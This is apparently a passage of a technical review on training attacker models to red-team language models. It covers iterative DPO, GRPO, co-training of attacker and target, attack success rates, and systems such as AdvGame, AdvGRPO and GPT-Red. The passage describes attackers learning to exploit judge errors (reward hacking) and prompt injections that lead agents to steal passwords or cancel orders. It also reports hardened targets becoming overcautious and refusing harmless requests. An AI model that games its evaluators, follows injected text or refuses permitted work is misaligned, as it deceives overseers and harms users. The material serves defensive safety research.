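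Training also made Zephyr more resistant to attacks it had not been trained against. Over the three rounds, the success rate of ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RedQueen fell from 57.5% to 19.5%.

Longer conversations did not help the attacker. The average harm score of the responses it drew peaked at 3.49 in the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth, perhaps because its training conversations stopped at five turns. Guo and colleagues report that the final attacker was more harmful and more varied than the other multi-turn methods they tested. But they didn't train a version without the variety bonus, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed.

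### Choosing opponents from earlier rounds

A tournament can guide training as well as measure it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every version of its attacker and of the guardrail the attacker tries to get past. Both sides improve by rewriting a library of written instructions, without changing the models' weights. It uses the success rates between versions to find the mix of old and new attackers that does best against the guardrails' best reply, and a matching mix of guardrails. Each update then trains against up to three opponents chosen this way. The aim is to stop a fix for the newest attack from reopening an older weakness.

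On Diao and colleagues' Llama results, this calculation would pick R3 and T3, because R3 is the strongest attacker against every target and T3 is the safest target against every attacker. On the Qwen results, it would pick R2 instead of R3, though the difference is small (1.3% versus 1.1%). Earlier opponents should matter more in longer experiments, where either side has more time to forget.

Even a full tournament only includes opponents from one experiment. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked the released targets from two earlier co-training projects with a new attacker that combines strategies collected from public sources. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of them. A more modest check is to repeat the whole experiment and test each run's models against opponents from the other run, as *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*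 describes for evolved programs.

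## Why do gains level off or reverse, and what delays it?

Gains level off because training mostly shifts probability towards strategies the attacker already has, and the best of those strategies limits how much it can improve. Gains reverse when the attacker's prompts become too similar to one another to learn from, or when it learns to trigger the judge's mistakes instead of real failures. Developers can delay both, but a remedy for one often doesn't help with the other.

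### The ideal case

The ideal attacker is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by exp(r / β), and resetting the reference applies that factor again in every round. After T rounds,

π_T(a | g) ∝ π_0(a | g) · exp(T · r(g, a) / β)

where π_0 is the first attacker and ∝ means "is proportional to". Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, derive the same rule for models trained on tasks with checkable answers. With a fixed reference, T drops out of the formula.

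If the target changes, each round has its own reward, and the rewards add up:

π_T(a | g) ∝ π_0(a | g) · exp([r_1(g, a) + ... + r_T(g, a)] / β)

Suppose an attacker has three strategies and faces a fixed target. Strategy A makes up 90% of its prompts and works 5% of the time. B makes up 8% and works 50% of the time, and C makes up 2% and works 60% of the time. The reward is the success rate, β is 0.2, and the reference is reset every round. Each round multiplies the weight of A by 1.3, of B by 12.2 and of C by 20.1. The last column gives the chance that two random prompts use different strategies.

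| Round | A | B | C | ASR | Two prompts differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 9.7% | 18% |
| 1 | 45.6% | 38.5% | 15.9% | 31.0% | 62% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 55.4% | 37.7% | 50.6% | 55% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 35.1% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 59.7% | 5% |

The success rate triples in round one but rises by only 1.5 points in round four. It can never exceed 60%, the success rate of C. With a fixed reference, the ideal attacker would stay at 31.0% no matter how many rounds followed.

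The gain from a small amount of extra training depends on the variance in success rates among the prompts the attacker currently writes. In the example, the variance rises from 0.020 to 0.058 in round one, as the attacker spreads its prompts across good and bad strategies. By round four it has fallen to 0.002, because almost every prompt belongs to B or C, which have similar success rates.

Variety rises at first because training makes the dominant strategy less likely, and it falls later as C becomes dominant. Tava found this pattern in two of three co-training runs. The average distance between attacks on the same request was 41% above its starting value after one update in the first run, and 66% above it after two updates in the second. In both runs it later fell well below its starting value. In the third run it barely rose. Part of the later fall came from longer prompts, which tend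 to look more alike on this measure. Comparing prompts of similar length reduces the final loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%.

A changing target can reverse the ranking of two strategies. Suppose one works 60% of the time against the first target but 5% against each of the next two, while another works 30% of the time against all three. With β at 0.2, training favours the first strategy by a factor of 4.5 after one round, but the second by a factor of 2.7 after three. Updating the target therefore favours attacks that keep working after several updates, which may be one reason Diao and colleagues' later attackers did so well against outside models.

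### What the ideal case leaves out

The main assumption is that no new strategy appears. Suppose the attacker in round four also had a strategy D that worked 90% of the time but made up only one in a million of its prompts. D would need about nine more ideal rounds to become as common as C. In practice, D might never become that common, because a batch of 25,000 prompts, the size Diao and colleagues used, would include it only about once in 40 rounds.

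Shu and colleagues show that making a rare success common takes on the order of 1/p samples, where p is the chance of success per sample. More passes over the same batch cannot make up for successes it doesn't contain. Sampling a new batch from the current model helps if successes are rare, but not if they never occur.

The example also treats the success rate, p, as the reward. DPO on yes-or-no verdicts implies a different reward, log[p / (1 − p)], which would take the ideal attacker to 56.5% in one round instead of four. Real attackers learn far more slowly because each round has a limited number of training steps.

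Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, can make the best response exponentially rare even as the average reward rises. This can happen even if the model gives the best response fairly often at first, and a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model doesn't prevent it.

Gains level off or reverse because REINFORCE changes a response's weight in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Suppose the attacker writes response A 20% of the time, B 75% and C 5%. A small update raises the average success rate but makes C rarer, because B gains much more weight. According to Huang and colleagues, resetting the reference model counters this because developers can then keep each round's changes small and still make progress over many rounds.

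Their guarantees cover several reinforcement learning methods and a loss similar to the one Guo and colleagues used for their target, but not DPO. They also concern only the best responses. An attacker that always wrote the same perfect prompt would satisfy them, so resets may protect C but not variety.

### Why useful pairs run out

A yes-or-no judge yields pairs only on goals with mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure. If each of n attacks succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n. For five attacks per goal:

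| Success rate per attack | Chance of a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

Once the attacker succeeds more than half the time, further improvement leaves fewer pairs of successful and failed attacks to train on. An attacker that succeeds 99% of the time would need 230 attempts at a goal to have a 90% chance of at least one failure.

The formula overestimates the share of goals with mixed results when some goals are much harder than others. Tava had the attacker write 16 attacks per goal, with a typical success rate of 4% early in training and 40% late. The formula predicts mixed results on about 50% of goals early and almost all of them late, but the actual shares were 39% and 89%.

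A judge that gives graded scores can rank attacks that all fail or all succeed. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against financial-services guardrails (filters that screen requests to a model and its responses). Their judge scored compliance from 0 to 1, so a partial success earned more than a flat refusal. They also skipped any goal on which the scores barely differed. Standard DPO doesn't skip these goals, and it treats small score differences the same as large ones. Graded scores can therefore keep the number of pairs high even when the differences between winners and losers are mostly noise.

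### How an attacker narrows its own training data

Part of the narrowing comes from the objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse in reinforcement learning to maximising the average reward and argues that a KL penalty only opposes it. In the worked example, the attacker ends up writing C 97% of the time even though training goes perfectly.

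Small batches make the problem worse. If C makes up 2% of prompts and the attacker writes five per goal, C is missing from about 90% of goals. Pairs on those goals provide no evidence that C is better, so a good strategy may disappear by chance before training can reinforce it. The next batch comes from the narrower attacker and contains even fewer alternatives.

DPO can also carry mistakes forward through the reference model. *TPMM-DPO* points out that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, the next round's loss measures progress from the distorted model. Errors can then grow from round to round, and performance can fluctuate.

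Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families to track which strategies survived. Before training, 65% of successes asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, and none used a hypothetical or fictional scenario. In the last three updates, 16% asked for another format and 63% used a hypothetical or fictional scenario. The pre-training figures come from only 20 successes, but the use of these scenarios grew greatly at every prompt length. Their share of successes in the final update varied across the three runs, at 79%, 63% and 32%.

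The attacker in *Learning to Attack and Defend* narrowed similarly, almost always presenting its request as research for a thriller or crime novel and changing only the wording. Both this attacker and Tava's were trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how quickly DPO would narrow an attacker.

Iterative DPO has shown a comparable reversal outside red teaming. *BideDPO* (2025), which trains an image generator on its own outputs, reports steady improvement through round three and a slight decline in round four. The paper suggests that the training images had become less varied and that the model was fitting quirks of the scoring model. An attacker model also risks likelihood displacement when the winning and losing attacks in its training pairs are very similar.

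### When the attacker learns the judge's mistakes

Repeated training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose we add a trick to the worked example that never gets the target to misbehave, but that the judge counts as a success 70% of the time. At first the trick makes up one prompt in a thousand, taken from A's share.

| Round | ASR according to the judge | Real ASR |
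|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| 6 | 63.7% | 31.7% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 7.3% |

Real success peaks in round three and then falls sharply, while the judge's scores rise in every round. In the first two rounds, the trick is so rare that a spot check of the attacks would probably miss it.

Real judges make errors like this. Liu and colleagues found 274 attacks that their judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had wrongly credited with making the target break a particular rule. The judge's explanations suggested that it had detected some other undesirable behaviour. One of the researchers reviewed all 274 cases and confirmed the errors. The team had selected these cases because they looked suspicious, so we can't use the number to estimate how common such errors are. The cases also don't show that the attacker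 had learned to cause the errors.

An attacker can also cheat by changing the task. In another experiment by Liu and colleagues, the attacker had to hide a given piece of personal data in a message so that a detector would miss it. The easiest way to avoid detection was to leave the data out, so they gave no credit unless the original data was present. This was hard to check because some valid attacks disguised the data with unusual characters. On 800 test cases, an earlier language-model checker wrongly reported that the data was present in 13.5% of the messages without it, compared with 2.5% for the best of the newer checkers.

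Even a correctly measured score can reward the wrong thing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an attacker that could choose which string it had to make a defended model produce. It learned to score highly by repeating the string many times, since language models tend to continue repetition, but the high score revealed almost nothing about the defence.

An attacker can only exploit a mistake that it triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this by training models on maths problems with a language model as the judge. One judge was designed to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around it, and a model began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. A model that had not been primed with such answers wrote only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole. A rare loophole may therefore go unnoticed for many rounds, but attacks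 that exploit it may spread quickly once the attacker has found it often enough.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The main remedies address different faults:

| Fault | Remedy | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets worse after a peak | Test every round and keep the best attacker | Does not raise the peak |
| The judge's mistakes spread | Use a second judge or human review | The second judge makes mistakes too |
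| Mixed results become rare | Use new goals or a stronger target | If attacks always fail, there are still no pairs |
| Prompts become too similar | Reward variety | New wording can pass for a new strategy |

Early stopping requires little beyond the tests themselves, but it depends on how developers choose the best round. In the judge-error example, developers would choose round ten if they relied on the judge's score, when real success is 7.3%, and round three if they used an independent check. The best round also depends on what the attacker is for. *ImProver 2* chose its final model from round two for one measure and from round three for the other two. A red team could likewise use a late attacker to test a target and an earlier, more varied one to write training data.

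Restarting from the first model each round limits how much errors accumulate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared this with continuing from the previous round's model, over four rounds of chatbot training. The training used reinforcement learning with a small reward model that was retrained each round, and a much larger model stood in for human raters. Gains became small after about three rounds. Models that restarted from the original were the most robust, while those that continued from the previous round over-optimised in round two and never recovered.

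Restarting also loses earlier progress. With a fixed reward, an ideal attacker that restarts every round from the original model and uses it as the reference would stay at 31.0% in the worked example. Wolf and colleagues avoided this partly by improving the reward model between rounds, and got the best results by training it on the preferences from all rounds so far. Attacker developers rarely retrain the judge. Adding corrected verdicts to the judge's training data after each round would address the cause of judge exploitation more directly than restarting the attacker.

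*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compromises between a fixed reference and a full reset by penalising distance from both the original model and the latest one. If the two count equally, the influence of past rounds halves with each new round, so the total reward factor approaches but never exceeds exp(2r / β). In the example, the attacker would approach 50.6%, the level it reaches after two full resets, while keeping more variety than it would after ten resets.

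A second judge can catch some of the first one's mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested a model called Jev, which rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. But on a broader set of attacks, it recognised only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had recorded, so it might also discard real ones. Liu and colleagues did not train an attacker with Jev as the judge, which would be a better test of its usefulness.

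### New goals and stronger targets

New goals help most when the attacker sometimes succeeds on them and sometimes fails. Guo and colleagues drew 600 goals per round from a pool of 2,073, but they also rewarded variety and updated the target, so their results don't show how much the new goals contributed. Liu and colleagues' system wrote new goals and made them less specific as successes accumulated. They warn that it could still repeat goals, including ones where the judge had wrongly counted an attack as a success.

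Updating the target can restore the supply of pairs, but a target that improves too quickly leaves the attacker with few to learn from. With five attacks per goal and one response to each, the pair formula estimates that Diao and colleagues' final Llama attacker would have both successes and failures on about 22% of goals against the original target and 78% against the final one. Their final Qwen attacker would have both on only about 5% of goals against the final target.

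*Learning to Attack and Defend* found that the target dominated the attacker when both models started untrained, because resisting weak attacks was easier than discovering new ones. The final target was safer when the attacker was trained alone first. Developers can also vary the opponents, as Wallace and colleagues did by training GPT-Red against several defenders. They can also use averaged copies of the models to write the training data, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*.

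### Rewarding variety

The most direct remedy for repetitive prompts is to reward the attacker for writing different ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) explicitly aims for diversity as well as success, and separates writing goals from writing attacks so that both can vary.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* added a bonus for attacks that differed in meaning from a set of reference attacks. The attacker succeeded slightly less often on goals like those in training but more often on other kinds of goals, and its successful attacks were more varied. But with some settings the bonus made training collapse, and the paper did not identify the cause.

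Making word choice more random is less effective. *Learning to Attack and Defend* compared three versions of an attacker after 200 training steps. A bonus for randomness raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Another method, which balanced the updates that increase and decrease randomness, had a success rate of 83.8%, but the average distance stayed at 0.30. With the bonus, the attacker used a few more disguises, such as training courses and documentaries, but still placed almost every request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

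*CoFiBreak* (2026) therefore rewards variety in strategy as well as content. It also argues that ordinary distance measures are misleading because they partly reflect what an attack asks for instead of how it asks. Its attacker reached a best-of-10 success rate of 98.8% on AdvBench and found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative. Judging the strategies cost about $24 per training run. However, the method uses a fixed list of strategies and can't add new ones during training.

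A more radical option is to divide each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes get larger rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows that the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the worked example, the model would produce 4% A, 43% B and 52% C, and would succeed 53% of the time overall. This would lower the success rate by at most seven percentage points and keep B in regular use, which seems a good trade when the attacks will become training data for the target.

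### The Frank-Wolfe method

Li and colleagues developed a version of repeated DPO that penalises prompts earlier attackers would have written. It starts from a limitation of beta. The KL penalty in DPO rewards variety and fluency together, and one setting controls both. Li and colleagues wanted to reward variety more strongly, so they gave each its own weight:

average of log p_T(y | a) + β₁ · (variety) − β₂ · (lack of fluency)

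Here p_T(y | a) is the probability that the target writes the goal text y after attack a. Variety is the attacker's entropy, the average of −log π(a | g). Lack of fluency is the average of −log p_T(a), which is high when the attack is unlikely under the target. If β₁ equals β₂, this is the ordinary DPO objective. The difference λ = β₁ − β₂ is the extra weight on variety.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, handles an awkward objective by replacing part of it with a straight-line approximation. It solves the easier problem, mixes the answer into the current solution and repeats. For the entropy term, the slope at the current solution is −log π̄(a | g) minus a constant, where π̄ is the average of the attackers trained so far. The method then works as follows:

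1. Train the first attacker with ordinary repeated DPO.
2. Return to the imitation-trained attacker and train a new one with DPO, using the reward log p_T(y | a) − λ · log π̄(a | g).
3. Add the new attacker to the average, with equal weight for each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. To write an attack with the combined model, pick one of the attackers at random.

Suppose one prompt elicits the goal text with probability 0.9, and earlier attackers would write that prompt with a log-probability of −30. Another elicits it with probability 0.37, but its log-probability under the earlier attackers is −50. With λ at 0.5, the rewards are −0.1 + 15 = 14.9 and −1 + 25 = 24, so the less effective prompt gets the higher reward because earlier attackers were less likely to write it. Longer prompts usually have lower probabilities, so the penalty may also favour longer prompts. DPO's own penalty, weighted by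 β₂, is meant to keep the prompts readable.

In the jailbreaking experiments, each attacker went through up to 15 rounds of DPO, and the penalty used its more varied round-two version.

The table gives results for three kinds of goal. The web-text score is the average log-probability of the goal text, so values closer to zero are better. The success rates are best-of-25.

| Attacker | Web text: score | Web text: entropy | Harmful strings: ASR | Harmful strings: entropy | Harmful behaviours: ASR | Harmful behaviours: entropy |
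|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −1.229 | 0.897 | 2.6% | 0.354 | 42% | 0.333 |
| First (ordinary DPO) | −0.922 | 0.400 | 98.8% | 0.107 | 98% | 0.299 |
| Second | −1.406 | 2.578 | 95.3% | 0.483 | 88% | 0.287 |
| Third | −1.255 | 1.662 | 97.6% | 0.644 | 80% | 0.394 |
| Fourth | −1.015 | 1.088 | 98.1% | 1.697 | 86% | 0.551 |
| All four combined | −1.150 | 1.432 | 97.7% | 3.416 | 98% | 2.079 |

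On web text, the combined attacker had a worse average score than ordinary DPO, but its best attempts scored better (−0.528 against −0.621). Its variety helped because different strategies worked on different goals. The first attacker mostly asked for repetition, the second opened with a table of facts, and the third wrote passages that led naturally to the goal text.

The harmful-string results are less convincing evidence of new strategies. In the paper's examples, all four attackers ask the target to repeat the string, and the later prompts contain garbled filler, which can raise entropy without adding a new strategy. The combined entropy of 3.416 is also hard to interpret because it should be no more than about 2.1. The four attackers average 0.73, and mixing four models equally can add at most log 4, or 1.39. Li and colleagues may have calculated the combined figure differently or used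 other versions of the attackers.

For hallucinations, the combined attacker succeeded on 85.2% of goals, compared with 83.7% for ordinary DPO. Pooling 25 attempts from each of three attackers raised the success rate to 93%, but some of that gain must come from having 75 attempts instead of 25.

Penalising old prompts does not prevent a plateau either. When Li and colleagues extended their web-text experiment to nine attackers, the second attacker had a lower score, lower fluency and higher entropy than the first. After that, the score and fluency improved and entropy slowly declined. The method had largely converged after about four attackers, so most of the extra variety came from the first few changes of strategy.

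## Does DPO make better attackers than imitation or online reinforcement learning?

DPO has usually beaten imitation when researchers trained attackers both ways in the same experiment. It is less clear whether DPO also beats online reinforcement learning. The most successful recent attackers learned online, but they were also bigger, used more compute or had a way to search for attacks. None of the papers on them tests a DPO attacker trained under the same conditions.

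### Learning only from successes

MART (Ge et al., 2023) trained its attacker by imitation alone. In each of four rounds, the attacker wrote new prompts modelled on ones that had already worked. MART then trained the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe responses, and the target on its own safe and helpful responses. After the four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts fell by as much as 84.7%, and it was still about as helpful on ordinary prompts. These results show that imitation can produce useful attacks for hardening a target, but they give little evidence of how strong the attacker became.

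Diao and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning only for training the target. Their comparison doesn't show that DPO trains better attackers, because learning to refuse known attacks is a different task from finding new ones.

Zhu and Yang trained attackers with both DPO and imitation. DPO clearly did better, and imitation left the attacker slightly worse than before training. Hardy and colleagues compared imitation with IPO and found that IPO won easily against GPT-2, but imitation won against Llama-3.1 8B.

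DPO could plausibly do better than imitation because imitation copies everything about a successful attack, including parts that had nothing to do with its success. DPO trains on pairs of attacks, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely, so much of the effect on what they have in common cancels out.

Developers can usually use both imitation and DPO. Li et al. and Diao et al. both started with imitation and then switched to DPO, which works best once the attacker can write plausible attacks.

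### How GRPO works

Most of the online attackers discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks and a judge gives each one a reward. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A is called the advantage. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks, and the judge gives each success a 1 and each failure a 0.

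| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – |

When only one of the eight attacks on a goal succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, which helps the attacker learn from rare discoveries. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. DPO has the same problem when verdicts are yes-or-no.

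GRPO also limits how much the attacker can gain from one batch. For each token (a word or part of a word), training maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the current attacker divided by its probability under the attacker that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once a token in a good attack has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further earns nothing. A KL penalty usually holds the attacker near a reference model as well.

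With either GRPO or online DPO, the attacker can write new attacks before every update, so the two methods don't differ in access to fresh data. Unlike standard DPO, GRPO uses the size of every reward in the group, which adds information if the judge scores consistently and noise if it doesn't. GRPO also works best on attacks just written by the current attacker or a version only a few updates old, whereas DPO can use attacks from any source.

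### Online DPO in AdvGame

Meta's AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, uses online DPO to train an attacker and a target together. Its main predecessor, Self-RedTeam, used a single model for both roles. AdvGame uses separate models, on the grounds that a model that can write harmful attacks on request will be unsafe as a target.

Training starts from seed requests, some harmful and some harmless. The attacker rewrites a harmful seed to make the target comply, and rewrites a harmless seed to make the target avoid answering. From the second task, the target learns not to refuse everything. The ideal response to a harmful request is a deflection, in which the target engages with the user but offers only safe, related information.

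One training step works as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request.
2. A faithfulness judge checks whether each version still asks for the same thing.
3. The target writes two responses to each faithful version, without seeing the seed.
4. A second judge picks the better response to each version, which gives the target its preference pairs.
5. The judge then compares the two winning responses with each other and picks the one that suits the attacker better. The version that led to it becomes the attacker's winner.
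6. DPO updates both models.

If only one version is faithful, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the attacker gets no pair. Other criteria therefore matter only when both versions stay on the subject.

Without the faithfulness check, the attacker could be rewarded for changing the subject. It might turn a harmless question about cakes into one about bicycles, which the target would then answer. The judge in steps 4 and 5 receives only the seed and the responses, so it would mark the target as having dodged the question about cakes. Hiding the attack from this judge is still worthwhile because it gives the attacker fewer ways to influence the verdict.

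In AdvGame, the attacker's goal on a harmful seed is to make the target comply, while the target's goal is to deflect. On a harmless seed, the attacker's goal is to make the target deflect, while the target's goal is to comply. Gibberish helps neither side because it is neither a good answer nor a good deflection. If the attacker instead won whenever the target responded badly, it could succeed by confusing the target into writing gibberish.

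Because step 5 compares the winning responses, the attacker trains against a slightly better target than the current one. In the paper's tests, this choice led to a slightly better final target.

Averaged copies of the attacker and target generate the training data. Each copy's weights are a running average of the weights of the model being trained, with a decay rate of 0.95. That usually means each update keeps 95% of the old average, so the influence of any one update halves after about 14 more, but the paper's formula, read literally, gives the 95% to the new model instead. Averaging smooths out sudden changes, and the averaged copies also serve as the final attacker and target.

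### DPO and GRPO on two targets

AdvGame also has a GRPO variant, in which the judge gives scores instead of comparing pairs, and a variant based on IPO. Each was trained on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows attack success rates on three sets of fixed prompts, where lower is better for the target. Compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answered, and quality is the target's score on ArenaHard, a test of general usefulness.

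| Target | HarmBench, adversarial | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen, DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Qwen, IPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 91.6% | 64.4 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% | 51.5 |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama, DPO | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |
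| Llama, IPO | 9.6% | 6.3% | 43.3% | 78.8% | 39.2 |
| Llama, GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 20.7 |

On Qwen, DPO clearly did better than GRPO. On Llama, GRPO gave the lowest attack success rates, but the target answered fewer than half of the harmless requests and its quality score fell by more than a third. The target seems to have become safer partly by becoming less useful. The DPO version of Llama was also overcautious, though less so. The paper concludes that DPO and IPO consistently beat GRPO on safety, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama.

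The comparison also changes both the algorithm and the judge. DPO used a judge that compared pairs, while the GRPO results in the table come from a judge that scored responses one at a time. In a separate test on Qwen, GRPO with paired judging produced a safer but less useful target. The researchers prioritized usefulness, so they reported the version with individual scoring.

Generating the training data with averaged models may also have put GRPO at a disadvantage. Averaging made DPO's targets safer, but GRPO's were safer when the current models generated the data. The paper still lists averaging as part of the setup for every variant. GRPO's rewards fluctuated a lot during training on Qwen, and the researchers acknowledge that better tuning or reward design might help.

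### How strong was AdvGame's attacker?

The paper tests only one of its attackers, the one trained with DPO, and reports its best-of-10 score on HarmBench. The table compares this attacker with three established attack methods, all against the original targets.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, which optimises strings that are often unreadable | 61.6% | 42.8% |
| AdvGame attacker | 55.6% | 34.4% |
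| TAP, which searches a tree of prompts | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| PAIR, which revises prompts using the target's responses | 45.0% | 42.5% |

The attacker came second on Qwen and last on Llama, which is still respectable for a model that writes its prompts without searching or seeing any responses. But if every goal were equally hard, prompts that each succeeded only about 8% of the time would be enough for a best-of-10 score of 55.6%.

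*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives no score for the attacker before training, so we can't tell how much online DPO improved it. It also gives no score for the GRPO attacker. The DPO and GRPO attackers had nearly the same training setup, so running both against the same frozen targets would have given a direct comparison.

The paper's other tests also measure the target. The target was less safe when the researchers trained the attacker only to follow the required format than when they trained it fully. A judge that scored responses one at a time produced higher rewards than one that compared pairs, but the target was less safe and less useful. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards, probably because the models learned to exploit its weaknesses. These results favour a strong judge that compares pairs, but GRPO could use one too.

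### A stable version of GRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, describes AdvGRPO, a GRPO method that didn't have AdvGame's stability problems. It first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between updating the attacker and the target, ten steps at a time.

GPT-4.1 supplies several rewards. The main one is

a · (c + d) / 200

where a measures how well the response fits the goal, c how harmful it is and d how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A refusal earns close to nothing. But a detailed, relevant response with no harmful content at all can earn 0.5, so the attacker may get credit for attacks that draw out nothing dangerous. A second reward checks that the attack is coherent, follows the intended strategy and hasn't drifted from the goal. For attackers that reason before writing, a third penalises reasoning that talks itself out of the task. The method compares each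 reward with the rest of its group separately before adding them up, so that a reward with a narrow range doesn't get lost.

The main attackers trained against GPT-4.1. The table shows their success rates against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, which is a better test than AdvBench because the training goals came from AdvBench.

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 29.0% | 69.5% |
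| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five turns | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five turns | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, one turn | 0.5% | 71.0% |

The last row stands out most because that attacker had refused almost every time before training. Attacks from the 14B multi-turn attacker also transferred well, succeeding on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench goals against three small models it had not trained on.

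These gains show that GRPO can train strong attackers, but they don't show that it trains better ones than DPO. SEMA, the method that came closest in the tests, was also trained with GRPO and reached 84.5% on HarmBench with the same 14B base model. SEMA writes all the turns of an attack in advance, whereas AdvGRPO's attacker receives each response before writing the next message.

The AdvGRPO paper compares its hardened targets with AdvGame's, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. When both methods used a 7B attacker, AdvGame's target was safer on all four tests. On WildJailbreak, for example, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against AdvGame's target and 31.7% against AdvGRPO's. Both methods left compliance with harmless requests almost unchanged on another test, XSTest. AdvGRPO's target complied with 95.6% of these requests and AdvGame's with 81.2%, but this gap comes from the testing. The AdvGame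 figures are from the earlier AdvGame paper, which measured the original Qwen at 82.4%, while the Microsoft team measured it at 95.6%.

Chance could also account for much of the difference between methods. The Microsoft team repeated its co-training with three random seeds, and success rates on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. The standard deviation was 16.9 points when the team skipped the attacker's initial solo training. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if each was run only once.

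### GPT-Red

According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest documented safety training run. It trains an attacker and its targets against each other using self-play reinforcement learning, not DPO. The attacker started as GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best frontier model at the time.

Each training episode begins with an ordinary task for the target, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as stealing a password, and permission to change one piece of untrusted text that the target will read. It can then test drafts on the target with a tool that returns what the target did, often with the target's token probabilities and feedback from judges. The attacker revises its draft until it accepts the result or runs out of time.

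Programs and language models check that the final attack stays within the rules, and an invalid attack receives no reward. The target then resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker is rewarded if the target carries out the malicious goal, and the target is rewarded if it resists the attack and finishes its original task. Reinforcement learning updates both the attacker and the target.

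Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller experiments where attackers tried to make targets break a developer's instructions. They saved versions of both models during training and tested them against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every saved target. Diao and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO on Llama, so attackers can also improve steadily without reinforcement learning.

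Training the attacker alone made it more specialised. It did well against the target it had trained on but worse against others, and was more likely to settle on one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues report this without showing the data. In preliminary runs, self-play against one target often led to mode collapse as well. Adding more targets, especially ones with different strengths, forced the attacker to look for each target's weakness. After an early attacker trained against nine frozen targets, attacks that beat one of them often failed on others.

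GPT-Red's strength doesn't all come from training, however. In one test, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts. GPT-5.5 also became much more effective once it had access to the testing tool. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red also got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

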